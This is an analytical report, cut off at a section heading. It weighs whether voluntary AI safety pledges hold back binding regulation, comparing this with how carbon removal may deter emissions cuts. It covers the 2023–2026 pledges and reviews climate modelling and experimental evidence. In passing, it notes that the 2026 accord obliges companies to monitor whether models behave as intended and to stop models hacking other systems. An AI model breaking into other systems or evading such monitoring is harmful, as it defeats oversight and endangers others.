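# Do voluntary AI pledges displace law the way carbon removal may displace emissions cuts?

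## The two cases and the argument that links them

Since 2023 the American and British governments, among others, have collected voluntary safety pledges from the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The companies publicly promise to follow practices that no law requires, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. Does accepting these pledges make a government less likely to pass a law?

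Climate policy has a similar, older worry. Critics of carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, say that governments counting on it cut their emissions less, or later, than they otherwise would. Climate researchers call this effect mitigation deterrence and have studied it for longer than anyone has studied AI pledges. Evidence on AI pledges has had little more than three years to accumulate, and the climate research can add to it only if the two cases work alike.

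### Emissions cuts and their proposed substitutes

In this report, mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions at their source, for example by closing a coal plant, insulating houses or replacing petrol engines. Planting forests to absorb carbon counts here as carbon removal, although some writers also call it mitigation.

Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air after it has been emitted. A country can plant trees, build up carbon in farm soils, or run machines that use chemicals to capture carbon dioxide from the air and then pump it underground. Climate modellers have relied most on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Crops absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and its operator captures the gas and buries it. All of these methods lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which is also the aim of mitigation. But nobody knows whether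 they can work at the scale the models assume, and stored carbon can escape, as it does when a planted forest burns.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away from Earth, for instance with a haze of fine particles high in the atmosphere, but it would leave the greenhouse gases that cause the warming in place. It would act fast, and many people expect it to be cheap. If it were stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming it had been holding back would arrive quickly.

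The climate case involves two different substitutes for emissions cuts. Carbon removal is slow and expensive, but it acts on the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as mitigation does. Solar geoengineering is quick and acts on a symptom, warming. Neither has to exist at scale to have a political effect. A minister can relax an emissions target this year by citing carbon removal machines that may be built in 2050.

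### What the AI companies have promised

The first large pledge came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration brought seven companies to the White House and announced eight commitments. According to AGORA's archived copy of the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to have insiders and outside experts test their systems before release, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to help outsiders report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, study societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

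Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company behind the leaders could have signed it without taking on any obligations. When a second group of companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

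On paper, the first pledge, made in 2023, was a placeholder for law. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* records that the companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The fact sheet promised an executive order and a push for bipartisan legislation, and the White House described the pledges as a bridge to government action, according to McKay's *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts*. A later administration rescinded the executive order after it was issued, but nobody rescinded the pledges.

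The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would name thresholds at which a model's risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and set out what it would do if it could not. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. The promise is strong, but each company sets its own thresholds, consulting its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

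The companies make the Seoul promise specific in their own frameworks. Some of these are older than Seoul, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the frameworks describe capabilities that would pose a severe risk. The company tests its models for those capabilities, and a model that reaches one calls for stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve cover accountability and how the company will update the policy, but only nine cover how often it will run its tests.

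Those twelve are among the twenty Seoul signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others that had published nothing of the kind as of December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the newest pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September 2026. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies will adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. An outside auditor will assess the controls, and a committee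 of each company's board will review the reports. The accord set no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Sources differ on how many companies signed the earlier pledges, mainly because the lists grew.

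| Pledge | Round | Companies joining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 7 |
| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 15 |
| | July 2024 | Apple | 16 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. Others: Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 16 |
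| | February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | 20 |
| Joint Commitment | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 6 |

Wang and colleagues mention fifteen White House signatories but score sixteen companies. Both figures are right, because fifteen companies had signed by the end of 2023 and Apple later became the sixteenth. The UK government listed sixteen Seoul signatories in its May 2024 press release, and MLex (2025) reported four additions when the official list changed the following February.

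Every list of signatories has gaps. The White House list includes no Chinese companies, nor does it include xAI or the French developer Mistral. At Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at first, although the organisers had approached others beforehand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Two more Chinese companies joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, although both are important enough for the Future of Life Institute (2025) to include them among the eight developers whose Seoul record it tracks. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023 and 2024, attended the White House meeting of September 2026 but left without signing, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*.

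None of these promises gives any authority the power to fine a company or stop a release. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism even to monitor the 2023 commitments, and companies have kept them unevenly. The 2026 accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also came with no means of enforcement. A company that breaks its word may still be liable under existing law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris summit, notes that courts judging negligence look at what similar companies usually do, so a practice that begins as a pledge can become the standard a developer is judged against.

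The developers' voluntary commitments are weak, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls them the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable AI systems. If they also hold back the law that might replace them, the harm could be large.

### The argument

No one appears to have published the comparison with mitigation deterrence, so the argument here is a reconstruction, though parts of it exist elsewhere. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. A reader commenting on Wildeford's essay comes closer to the climate idea, warning that people cannot afford to "collectively lull ourselves into a false sense of safety" about such a fast-moving technology. On this view, pledges might do harm, whereas critics usually accuse them of doing nothing.

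Other critics make a different complaint, that pledges are insufficient. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories wrote that voluntary transparency would keep falling short unless Congress added binding federal standards. But even a very weak pledge may have no effect on whether Congress legislates, so evidence that pledges are weak does not by itself show that they displace law.

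Wildeford himself argues that pledges are a normal stage on the way to regulation, which is nearly the reverse of displacement. Wildeford's example is early airlines, which adopted safety practices through their trade associations that later became the foundation of formal aviation rules. Some supporters of the 2026 accord seem to want a different outcome. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation. The accord's text is noncommittal. The 2023 pledge was to last until regulation arrived, but the new one says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

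Put as strictly as the material allows, the argument from climate policy runs:

1. The prospect of carbon removal or solar geoengineering has weakened mitigation.
2. It did so because a promised remedy lowered the felt need for the costly one.
3. Voluntary pledges stand to binding regulation as those technologies stand to mitigation.
4. No difference between the two cases breaks the mechanism.

Therefore voluntary pledges weaken binding regulation.

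Premise 1 is the historical claim that carbon removal has deterred emissions cuts, which is harder to support than the plausible claim that it could. It requires a view of what governments would have done had nobody proposed removal. Researchers also distinguish several types of deterrence, which leave different evidence. "What mitigation deterrence means and how large it could be" covers the definition and the possible size, and "Whether carbon removal and geoengineering have weakened emissions cuts" covers the evidence.

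Premise 2 supplies the mechanism, and it needs its own support from the same climate evidence, because premise 1 could be true for another reason. Suppose removal has delayed mitigation mainly because economic models replace expensive cuts today with cheaper removal decades from now, and governments then adopt the models' targets. Removal would then have deterred mitigation without anyone feeling less urgency, but that would tell us little about AI law, which is not set by such models. The mechanism carries over to AI only if it works through what voters and officials feel they still need to do. That feeling was strong just before the latest AI accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Three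 years of pledges had evidently not reassured the public, though the poll cannot show whether the worry would have been greater without them or whether the September accord reduced it.

Premise 3 contains the analogy itself. It is appealing because in both cases a party facing an expensive duty offers something easier instead. But a pledge to commission outside tests covers the same conduct that a testing law would require, and a legislature can copy the pledge into a statute. Carbon removal provides no similar starting point for cutting emissions. "How a substitute rule differs from a substitute technology" discusses this difference. "When voluntary programmes reduce the demand for law" then covers direct research on pledges and regulation in older industries, which does not depend on the climate analogy.

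Premise 4 is the hardest to establish, because it denies that any relevant difference exists, and a defender can only answer proposed differences as they come up. Two look serious. The first is that a pledge cannot displace a law that was never coming. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap at a time when the president opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. The section "Pledges made where no binding law was in prospect" covers how much of the charge still holds in such conditions. The second is that AI systems change within months, which may make a delay in legislating more harmful than the climate comparison suggests, or may make an early law obsolete. The section "What rapid capability change does to the comparison" covers this difference.

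In the conclusion, "weaken" can mean that a law never passes, passes later, or passes with less in it, and a pledge might do one of these without the others. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. For example, companies could cite their pledges when lobbying against a bill, and defeat it, without anyone in government feeling safer. The mechanism and the conclusion therefore have to be judged separately in "How far the analogy holds".

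## What mitigation deterrence means and how large it could be

The social scientists Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield defined mitigation deterrence in 2018 as "the prospect of reduced or delayed mitigation" caused by "the introduction or consideration of another climate intervention". Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues credit them with the concept in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (2021).

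The word "prospect" means that deterrence can exist before any extra emissions occur, and "consideration" covers technologies that nobody has built. The other intervention can be of any type. It could be work on adaptation, such as building sea walls, which many people in the 1990s feared would take the pressure off emissions cuts. It could also be another kind of mitigation, as when a government waits for a new clean-energy technology instead of building the low-carbon power stations it already knows how to build. Because the definition isn't limited to technologies, it is easier to extend to pledges.

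This broad definition also covers cases where deterrence does no harm. McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*, distinguishes how well an intervention replaces emissions cuts from how well people believe it does. The danger grows with the gap between the two. If removal were as reliable as a cut and had no worse side effects, postponing some cuts would do little harm. Reynolds (2015), in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, argues that cutting emissions somewhat less in response to climate engineering could even bring net benefits to people and the environment.

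### Why "moral hazard" is a disputed name

Much of the literature calls the same worry moral hazard, a term from nineteenth-century insurance. In the economists' version, the owner of an insured building does not pay for fire protection, and the insurer, who cannot see this, bears the loss if the building burns.

Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, call "moral hazard" a misnomer for geoengineering. Moral hazard needs two parties with conflicting incentives, but when a society eases off emissions cuts because it expects geoengineering, it makes both decisions itself. They think this is closer to a lack of self-control. They also dislike the term's implication that any trade-off between the two measures is a moral failing, and prefer "crowding out". According to Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*,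 many experts share the objection to the term.

The insurance sense still partly applies, because a government that delays cuts in the 2020s leaves people in the 2080s to bear the consequences if removal fails. But unlike an insurer, people who are not yet born can't raise the premium or refuse to sell the policy.

Risk compensation, the term Reynolds uses, requires only one party. People who feel safer take more risks, like a driver who speeds up after fastening a seat belt. Mitigation deterrence can happen without any change in how people perceive danger. Suppose cheap removal credits enter a carbon market and lower the price of a permit. A steelmaker that has never heard of carbon removal may then buy permits instead of a cleaner furnace, which delays an emissions cut even though its managers feel no safer than before.

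SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, a guide to research on reflecting sunlight, uses another name because "deterrence" suggests a threat of harm. Jebari and colleagues have a deeper objection to both "moral hazard" and "mitigation deterrence". An insurer who knows that customers will become less careful can only decide how to price a policy, but a government can introduce removal and also pass rules that keep emissions falling. They argue that talk of deterrence makes removal and mitigation look like alternatives, and so may itself encourage replacing mitigation with removal. They would rather compare whole packages of policies.

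That is good advice for a minister designing a policy, but a government that could do both may still do only one. *Beyond ‘doing both’ (2026)* criticises the common assurance that the world needs removal as well as emissions cuts, because people who offer it rarely explain how to achieve both. On this view, the assurance alone does little to counteract deterrence.

### Three ways removal could add carbon to the air

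In 2020 McLaren estimated how much extra carbon could be left in the atmosphere by 2100 because of deterrence, in a world aiming to limit warming to 1.5 °C. The estimate covers carbon removal but not solar geoengineering. It is measured in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon, and each tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. McLaren describes three ways deterrence could add this carbon.

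**Substitution and failure.** Suppose a country plans to remove 100 million tonnes of carbon by 2060 and, because of that plan, lets its industries emit 70 million tonnes more than they otherwise would. If the removal fails completely, those 70 million tonnes stay in the air. The other 30 million tonnes aren't removed either, but McLaren doesn't count them as deterrence because the country didn't give up any emissions cuts for them. Removal can fail because the technology never becomes affordable or captures less than its designers expected, because a forest burns, or because a company turns the captured carbon into fuel and sells it.

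McLaren estimated the size of this route from the amount of carbon removal that climate models rely on to reach 1.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had put that amount at 71–281 gigatonnes by 2100. McLaren assumed that 70% of it would replace emissions cuts, which gives 50–197 gigatonnes. A separate modelling study that included machines for capturing carbon from the air put the removal needed at up to 327 gigatonnes, and 70% of that is 229. The published range is therefore 50–229 gigatonnes.

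**Rebounds.** Carbon removal can itself cause emissions. Oil companies already pump carbon dioxide into ageing fields to force out more oil. For each extra barrel, about 82 kilograms of carbon stays underground, but producing and burning the oil releases between 117 and 155 kilograms. McLaren estimated the total from oil recovery at 25–79 gigatonnes. Growing crops for bioenergy can also push farmers to clear land elsewhere, which could add as much as 55 gigatonnes. The two effects together total 25–134 gigatonnes.

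**Imagined offsets.** Suppose volunteers plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon, and then feel entitled to emit another 100 tonnes. The event's organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees each feel entitled to do the same. If all four act on that feeling, they emit 400 tonnes that they would otherwise have cut. Even if the trees absorb the full 100 tonnes, the atmosphere ends up with 300 tonnes more carbon than if nobody had planted them.

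Deterrence can happen by this route without an official plan or a technical failure. Each party's expectation may be reasonable on its own, but the removal cannot cover all of them. McLaren calls the result "mitigation foregone" and considers it the closest of the three routes to classic moral hazard.

Nobody has a count of imagined offsets, so McLaren used a proxy. Advocates often promise removal for $100 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide, so somebody might be tempted to skip any cut that costs more. Using cost estimates the IPCC published in 2007, McLaren put these expensive cuts at 543 gigatonnes of carbon. Of this, 80–176 gigatonnes are emissions that the 1.5 °C target still allows and another 71–281 are already assigned to removal, so neither part is really at risk. Subtracting both leaves 182–297 gigatonnes at risk.

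### Adding up the three estimates

The three highest figures shouldn't be added together. If a plan assigns more carbon to removal, more is at risk from substitution and failure, but fewer expensive emissions cuts remain for anyone to skip. A high figure for substitution and failure therefore goes with a low figure for imagined offsets.

| Gigatonnes of carbon by 2100 | Plans rely little on removal | Plans rely heavily on removal |
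|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 229 |
| Rebounds | 25 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 182 |
| Total | about 371 | 545 |
| Extra warming at 1.65 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes | 0.6 °C | 0.9 °C |
| Extra warming at 2.57 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes | 0.95 °C | 1.4 °C |

The total of 545 gigatonnes still mixes two sources. The 229 in it comes from the study in which 327 gigatonnes of removal were needed, but the 182 comes from subtracting the IPCC's smaller maximum of 281. Using the IPCC figures throughout gives a total of 513, which McLaren also reports. Using 327 throughout leaves only 136 gigatonnes of expensive cuts to be skipped, which gives a total of 499.

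The last two rows of the table depend on how strongly the climate responds to carbon. The IPCC's range was 0.73 to 2.57 °C of warming per 1,000 gigatonnes, with a midpoint of 1.65. The 1.4 °C in the summary of McLaren's paper combines the largest amount of carbon, 545 gigatonnes, with the strongest response. At the weakest response, the same amount would add 0.4 °C.

### How cost-minimising models build substitution in

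The 70% substitution rate comes from integrated assessment models, which combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate. A modeller typically sets a temperature target and a list of available technologies, and the model calculates the cheapest way to reach the target. The models also discount future costs, counting them for less than the same costs today. A $100 bill due in fifty years counts as about $9 at a discount rate of 5% a year, and about $61 at 1%.

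If the model allows excess emissions at first and removes them later, it often replaces an expensive cut in 2030 with a removal in 2080, because discounting reduces the removal's cost to almost nothing. This substitution follows from the target, the discount rate and the assumption that removal will work.

Removal can also replace emissions cuts that would otherwise have been made at the same time, and this can do harm even when all the removal works. *Large-Scale Carbon Removal Will Create Public Health, Economic, and Climate Trade-Offs* (Javadi, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2026) modelled two ways for the United States to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The removal-heavy route cost $11–13 trillion, compared with $16–20 trillion for the route with little removal. But the cheaper route kept more fossil fuel burning, and the dirtier air led to about 12,600 more premature deaths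 by mid-century.

*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant et al., 2021) examined what happens when modellers stop assuming that carbon removal is certain to succeed. The study used a model of the global energy system with two carbon budgets, one for limiting warming to about 1.75 °C and one for 2 °C. The model allowed for carbon removal through bioenergy, air-capture machines and new forests.

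They first ran the model in the usual way, with removal either certainly available or certainly unavailable. For a 1.75 °C warming limit and a 5% discount rate, the cheapest pathway emitted 28.6 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 with removal and 12.1 without it. At a 1% discount rate the figures were 20.1 and 10.7, so the higher rate widened the gap from about 9 gigatonnes to more than 16. The pathways without removal cost about 3% of world economic output over the century, instead of 1%.

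Grant's team then made removal uncertain, so the model's plans for the 2020s had to be set without knowing whether large-scale removal would be available after 2030. With a 20% chance of failure, the cheapest plan for 1.75 °C cut 2030 emissions to about 12 gigatonnes, almost exactly as low as if removal did not exist. The cut was this deep because a slow start followed by failed removal would put 1.75 °C out of reach, so any plan had to allow for failure, however unlikely. The 2 °C budget left more room to recover. Across the team's cases, a 20% risk of failure required between 3 and 17 gigatonnes of extra cuts in 2030.

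A third set of runs modelled decision-makers who could not see far ahead. In the worst run, they always expected carbon removal within ten years, but it never came. Emissions overshot the 1.75 °C budget by more than 400 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, and warming passed the target by about 0.3 °C. In the best run, they planned as if removal would never arrive, and when it did, they kept cutting emissions at the same pace. Removal then took out an additional 825 gigatonnes, and warming at the end of the century was about 1.2 °C. This cost only 20% more than meeting the target without removal.

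The best case depends on keeping removal and mitigation separate, so that removals never justify emissions. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate legal requirements for emissions cuts and removal. Javadi and colleagues also note that the slower move away from fossil fuels need not occur under binding limits of this kind. The modelled 70% substitution rate therefore applies when removal and cuts count towards the same target, but governments can set separate targets.

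### How far to trust the numbers

Grant's worst case can serve as a rough check on McLaren. Its 400 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide contain about 109 gigatonnes of carbon, which is within McLaren's range of 50–229 for substitution and failure. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the results come from the same family of models and use different temperature targets. Grant's work includes nothing that corresponds to imagined offsets, and McLaren's lowest total is more than three times as large as Grant's overshoot.

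McLaren calls the totals a preliminary estimate of a plausible worst case. They are not observations of what governments have done. To reach 229 gigatonnes, McLaren assumes that removal delivers nothing for about eighty years while governments keep counting on it. McLaren defends this assumption by comparison with nuclear fusion, which has kept its supporters for generations while remaining a few decades away. Partial failure is easier to imagine and can also be expensive. *Hedging our bet on forest permanence for the economic viability of climate* modelled a world that loses some of the forest carbon it had relied on. The loss of economic output was 0.63% if governments responded late and 0.25% if they had prepared.

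The substitution rate is also uncertain. McLaren's sources supported rates from 35% to 84%, and using those figures with the IPCC's removal range widens the estimate from 50–197 gigatonnes to 25–235. A bigger problem is that the rate measures the difference between a model run with removal and one without it, and the run without removal shows the cuts that a perfectly organised world would make. Actual governments might have missed most of those cuts even without removal, in which case removal would not have deterred them.

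Imagined offsets have the weakest support, although they make up 80% of the lower total and a third of the higher one. McLaren treats every cut costing more than $100 a tonne as at risk and assumes, for the worst case, that all of them are lost. The result also depends heavily on how much the world would emit without climate policy. A higher-emissions baseline, which McLaren calculated but left out of the totals, raises the estimate from 182–297 gigatonnes to 709–823. Some choices lower the estimate, since McLaren counts only carbon dioxide and omits any growth in emissions from public spending on removal. But the calculation also leaves out ways removal might help mitigation, for instance by making it cheaper to capture carbon at factory chimneys.

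Imagined offsets matter most for the comparison with AI pledges because they most closely resemble people making less effort when a remedy seems available. The method cannot measure how often people do this. If they skipped a tenth of the expensive cuts instead of all of them, imagined offsets would add 18–30 gigatonnes, or at most 0.05 °C of warming at the middle estimate of the climate's response.

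## Whether carbon removal and geoengineering have weakened emissions cuts

McLaren had to assume how many emissions cuts people would skip once another remedy seemed available. Other researchers have tried to observe this, mostly by telling people about carbon removal or solar geoengineering and then checking whether they care less about cutting emissions. A smaller number study companies and governments, whose decisions matter more. The experiments mostly cover solar geoengineering, while the studies of companies and governments cover carbon removal and carbon credits, so the two technologies should be assessed separately.

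### How individuals react

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, designed an experiment whose purpose participants could not easily guess. They recruited 2,500 Americans and kept the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read short texts on abortion and gene editing, plus one on either climate change and solar geoengineering, climate change and ordinary emissions cuts, or racism, depending on their group. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a charity, with a climate fund among the options. They could also click a link to a climate petition, and they rated a carbon tax on a five-point scale.

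Reading about geoengineering made almost no difference to donations, petition clicks or support for a carbon tax. Of the people who had read about it, 15.4% gave to the climate fund, compared with 14.8% of those who had read about racism. For clicking on the petition, the figures were 15.3% and 15.8%. Average support for the carbon tax was 3.71 against 3.80, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that any effect on donations was smaller than 5 percentage points, and their data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. A fall of 3 points would have meant a fifth fewer donors, so the experiment rules out a collapse in support but not a modest decline.

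Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found, in a comparison they had not planned, that people who read about geoengineering were less keen to cut their own emissions than people who read about ordinary emissions cuts, scoring 3.25 against 3.45. They do not count this as deterrence, because people who read about racism instead scored 3.29, about the same as the geoengineering group. Reading about emissions cuts seems to have raised intentions, while reading about geoengineering had no effect. That could still matter where attention is limited. If a news programme has time for only one climate item and covers geoengineering, its viewers miss an item on emissions cuts that might have raised their intentions.

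Merk and Wagner (2022) found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment, reported in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement*. They ran Facebook adverts for a large American environmental group and recorded the responses of about 340,000 users. In the first round, some adverts invited people to support "sensible" or "rational" policy on clean technology, and others used the same words about solar geoengineering. About the same share of users liked the group's page with either kind of advert.

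In the second round, the group's adverts invited people to sign up for a newsletter. Some described carbon removal or solar geoengineering as a distraction and asked for help with reducing emissions. Others described the technology as a way to limit climate change without emissions cuts and asked for help exploring it. All of them drew fewer sign-ups than an advert about emissions cuts alone, although the differences among conservatives could be due to chance.

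| Share of users who signed up | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Carbon removal as a distraction | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal instead of cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Solar geoengineering as a distraction | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering instead of cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

We can learn little about deterrence from the "instead of cuts" adverts, since people who ignored them may have preferred emissions cuts. The "distraction" adverts are more worrying because the group asked for the same help as in the advert on emissions cuts but got only about half the response from liberals and moderates. But these adverts were also nearly twice as long, which may have put people off. When Merk and Wagner repeated the messages with a request to like the page, most of the gap disappeared. Moderates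 even responded better to the advert calling solar geoengineering a distraction (3.56%) than to the one on emissions cuts alone (2.55%). Merk and Wagner found little to no support for deterrence or its opposite, and they warn that clicks on Facebook may not reflect broader beliefs.

In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) registered their analysis plan in advance and asked 2,509 Americans about policy directly. One group first read about solar geoengineering and its risks, another about emissions cuts, another about both, and the last about neither. Everyone then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel-efficiency standards and subsidies for renewable energy. Support was slightly higher in the groups that had read something, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The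 information was new to most people, since only about 20% of those who had not read about geoengineering knew that some experts consider releasing sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere promising, compared with about 70% of those who had.

This survey also bears on premise 2, the claim that a promised remedy makes people feel less need for the costly one. People who read about geoengineering became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts. They also became more likely to think that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies. Both shifts were modest, at 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations, but they are the opposite of what premise 2 requires.

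Some earlier studies did find deterrence. Antoan and colleagues report that Raimi and colleagues (2019) lowered Americans' support for emissions cuts by describing solar geoengineering very optimistically, suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. A more moderate description had no such effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo instead report that support fell, but that the size and significance of the fall depended on the description. In both accounts the wording mattered, and a company selling a technology has little reason to describe it moderately.

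There are fewer experiments on carbon removal. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that learning about removal may reduce support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less threatening, which is the mechanism in premise 2. The same four researchers, led by Hart, published another study in 2022. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, they controlled for the effect of simply thinking about climate change and found no deterrence. These two results leave the question open.

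Merk and two other colleagues found the reverse effect in 2016. In their experiment with about 650 people in Germany, those who learned about solar geoengineering were willing to spend more on carbon offsets. Researchers call this a "clarion call", in which people hear that scientists are considering something so drastic and conclude that the problem must be serious. Antoan and colleagues have doubts about the analysis because it adjusted for answers that participants gave after reading the information, which may have undone the benefit of random assignment. Offset spending is also an awkward measure here, because buying an offset means paying for a reduction elsewhere, which is one of the things critics fear people will do instead of cutting their own emissions.

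### How groups react

Surveys test people one at a time, but cutting emissions is a collective problem in which each country bears the cost of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. Cherry and colleagues built a game with this structure and had 120 students play it for money in groups of three.

In each round, a player received 100 tokens and decided how many to invest in mitigation, which reduced the whole group's losses. Some groups then had a second stage in which any player could deploy solar geoengineering for free. It could prevent only part of the remaining losses. Players wanted different amounts of it, and too much was as bad as too little. The highest amount anyone chose applied to the whole group, just as particles released by one country would affect its neighbours.

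For the first five rounds nobody had geoengineering, and players invested about 48 tokens in mitigation on average. Over the next ten rounds, players who still lacked it invested 32.6 tokens, while those who had gained the option invested 41. Cooperation usually decays in games like this, and the option seems to have slowed the decay. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players invested more in mitigation to give others less reason to deploy too much geoengineering. Groups still deployed about 25% more than was best for them. Novelty could also explain the difference in investment, because the game changed in round six for players who gained geoengineering, while the others kept playing the same game and may have been losing interest.

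Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, added the danger of side effects. In the simplest version of the game, four players start with 50 tokens each. Each token given to a common fund protects 1% of what every player has left. If all four think only of themselves, each should give 10 tokens. The fund then holds 40 tokens and protects 40%, so each player keeps 16 of their remaining 40. If each gave 25 instead, the fund would reach 100 and everyone would keep all 25 of their remaining tokens.

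If the fund falls short, any player can deploy geoengineering at no cost. If it works, all players keep the tokens they have left, but if it fails they lose everything. With a 90% chance of success, a player who gives nothing and relies on geoengineering would keep 45 tokens on average, far more than the 16 from selfish mitigation. In theory, mitigation should therefore fall to zero. With a 30% chance, the average is 15 tokens, slightly less than selfish mitigation, so in theory nobody should deploy geoengineering and mitigation should not change.

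The players did not behave as the theory predicted. In most versions of the game, they gave more when somebody might deploy geoengineering. The researchers found no significant increase only in the version with very little risk of side effects, so players seem to have given more because they feared the technology. Tree plantations and AI companies' safety pledges don't frighten people in the same way, so we can learn little from the result about carbon removal or voluntary AI pledges.

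Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, gave one player in each group a different role from the others. In a version from their book *Climate Games*, four "citizens" decide how much to give towards a target that would prevent a disaster, and a "policymaker" decides whether to use geoengineering. In the 2022 experiments, citizens did not give less because geoengineering was available, but policymakers expected that they would. According to Antoan and colleagues, this expectation discouraged policymakers from using geoengineering. Worrying that a useful measure will deter other efforts can therefore do harm, by keeping that measure out of use. The game does not show whether real policymakers would themselves do less to cut emissions, because its policymakers had no coal plants to close or lobbyists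 to face.

There is very little evidence that solar geoengineering has weakened emissions cuts (premise 1). Nobody has yet deployed it at a scale that could cool the planet, and most of the experiments found no effect or the opposite effect. Wagner and Merk wrote in 2019 that crowding out was "clearly real" and that vested interests would use geoengineering as another reason to do too little about emissions. Their forecast about vested interests is sensible, and a credible promise of cheap cooling could become a powerful excuse. But their Facebook experiments gave little support to the idea that merely discussing geoengineering weakens the desire to cut emissions.

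### Why companies and governments may react differently

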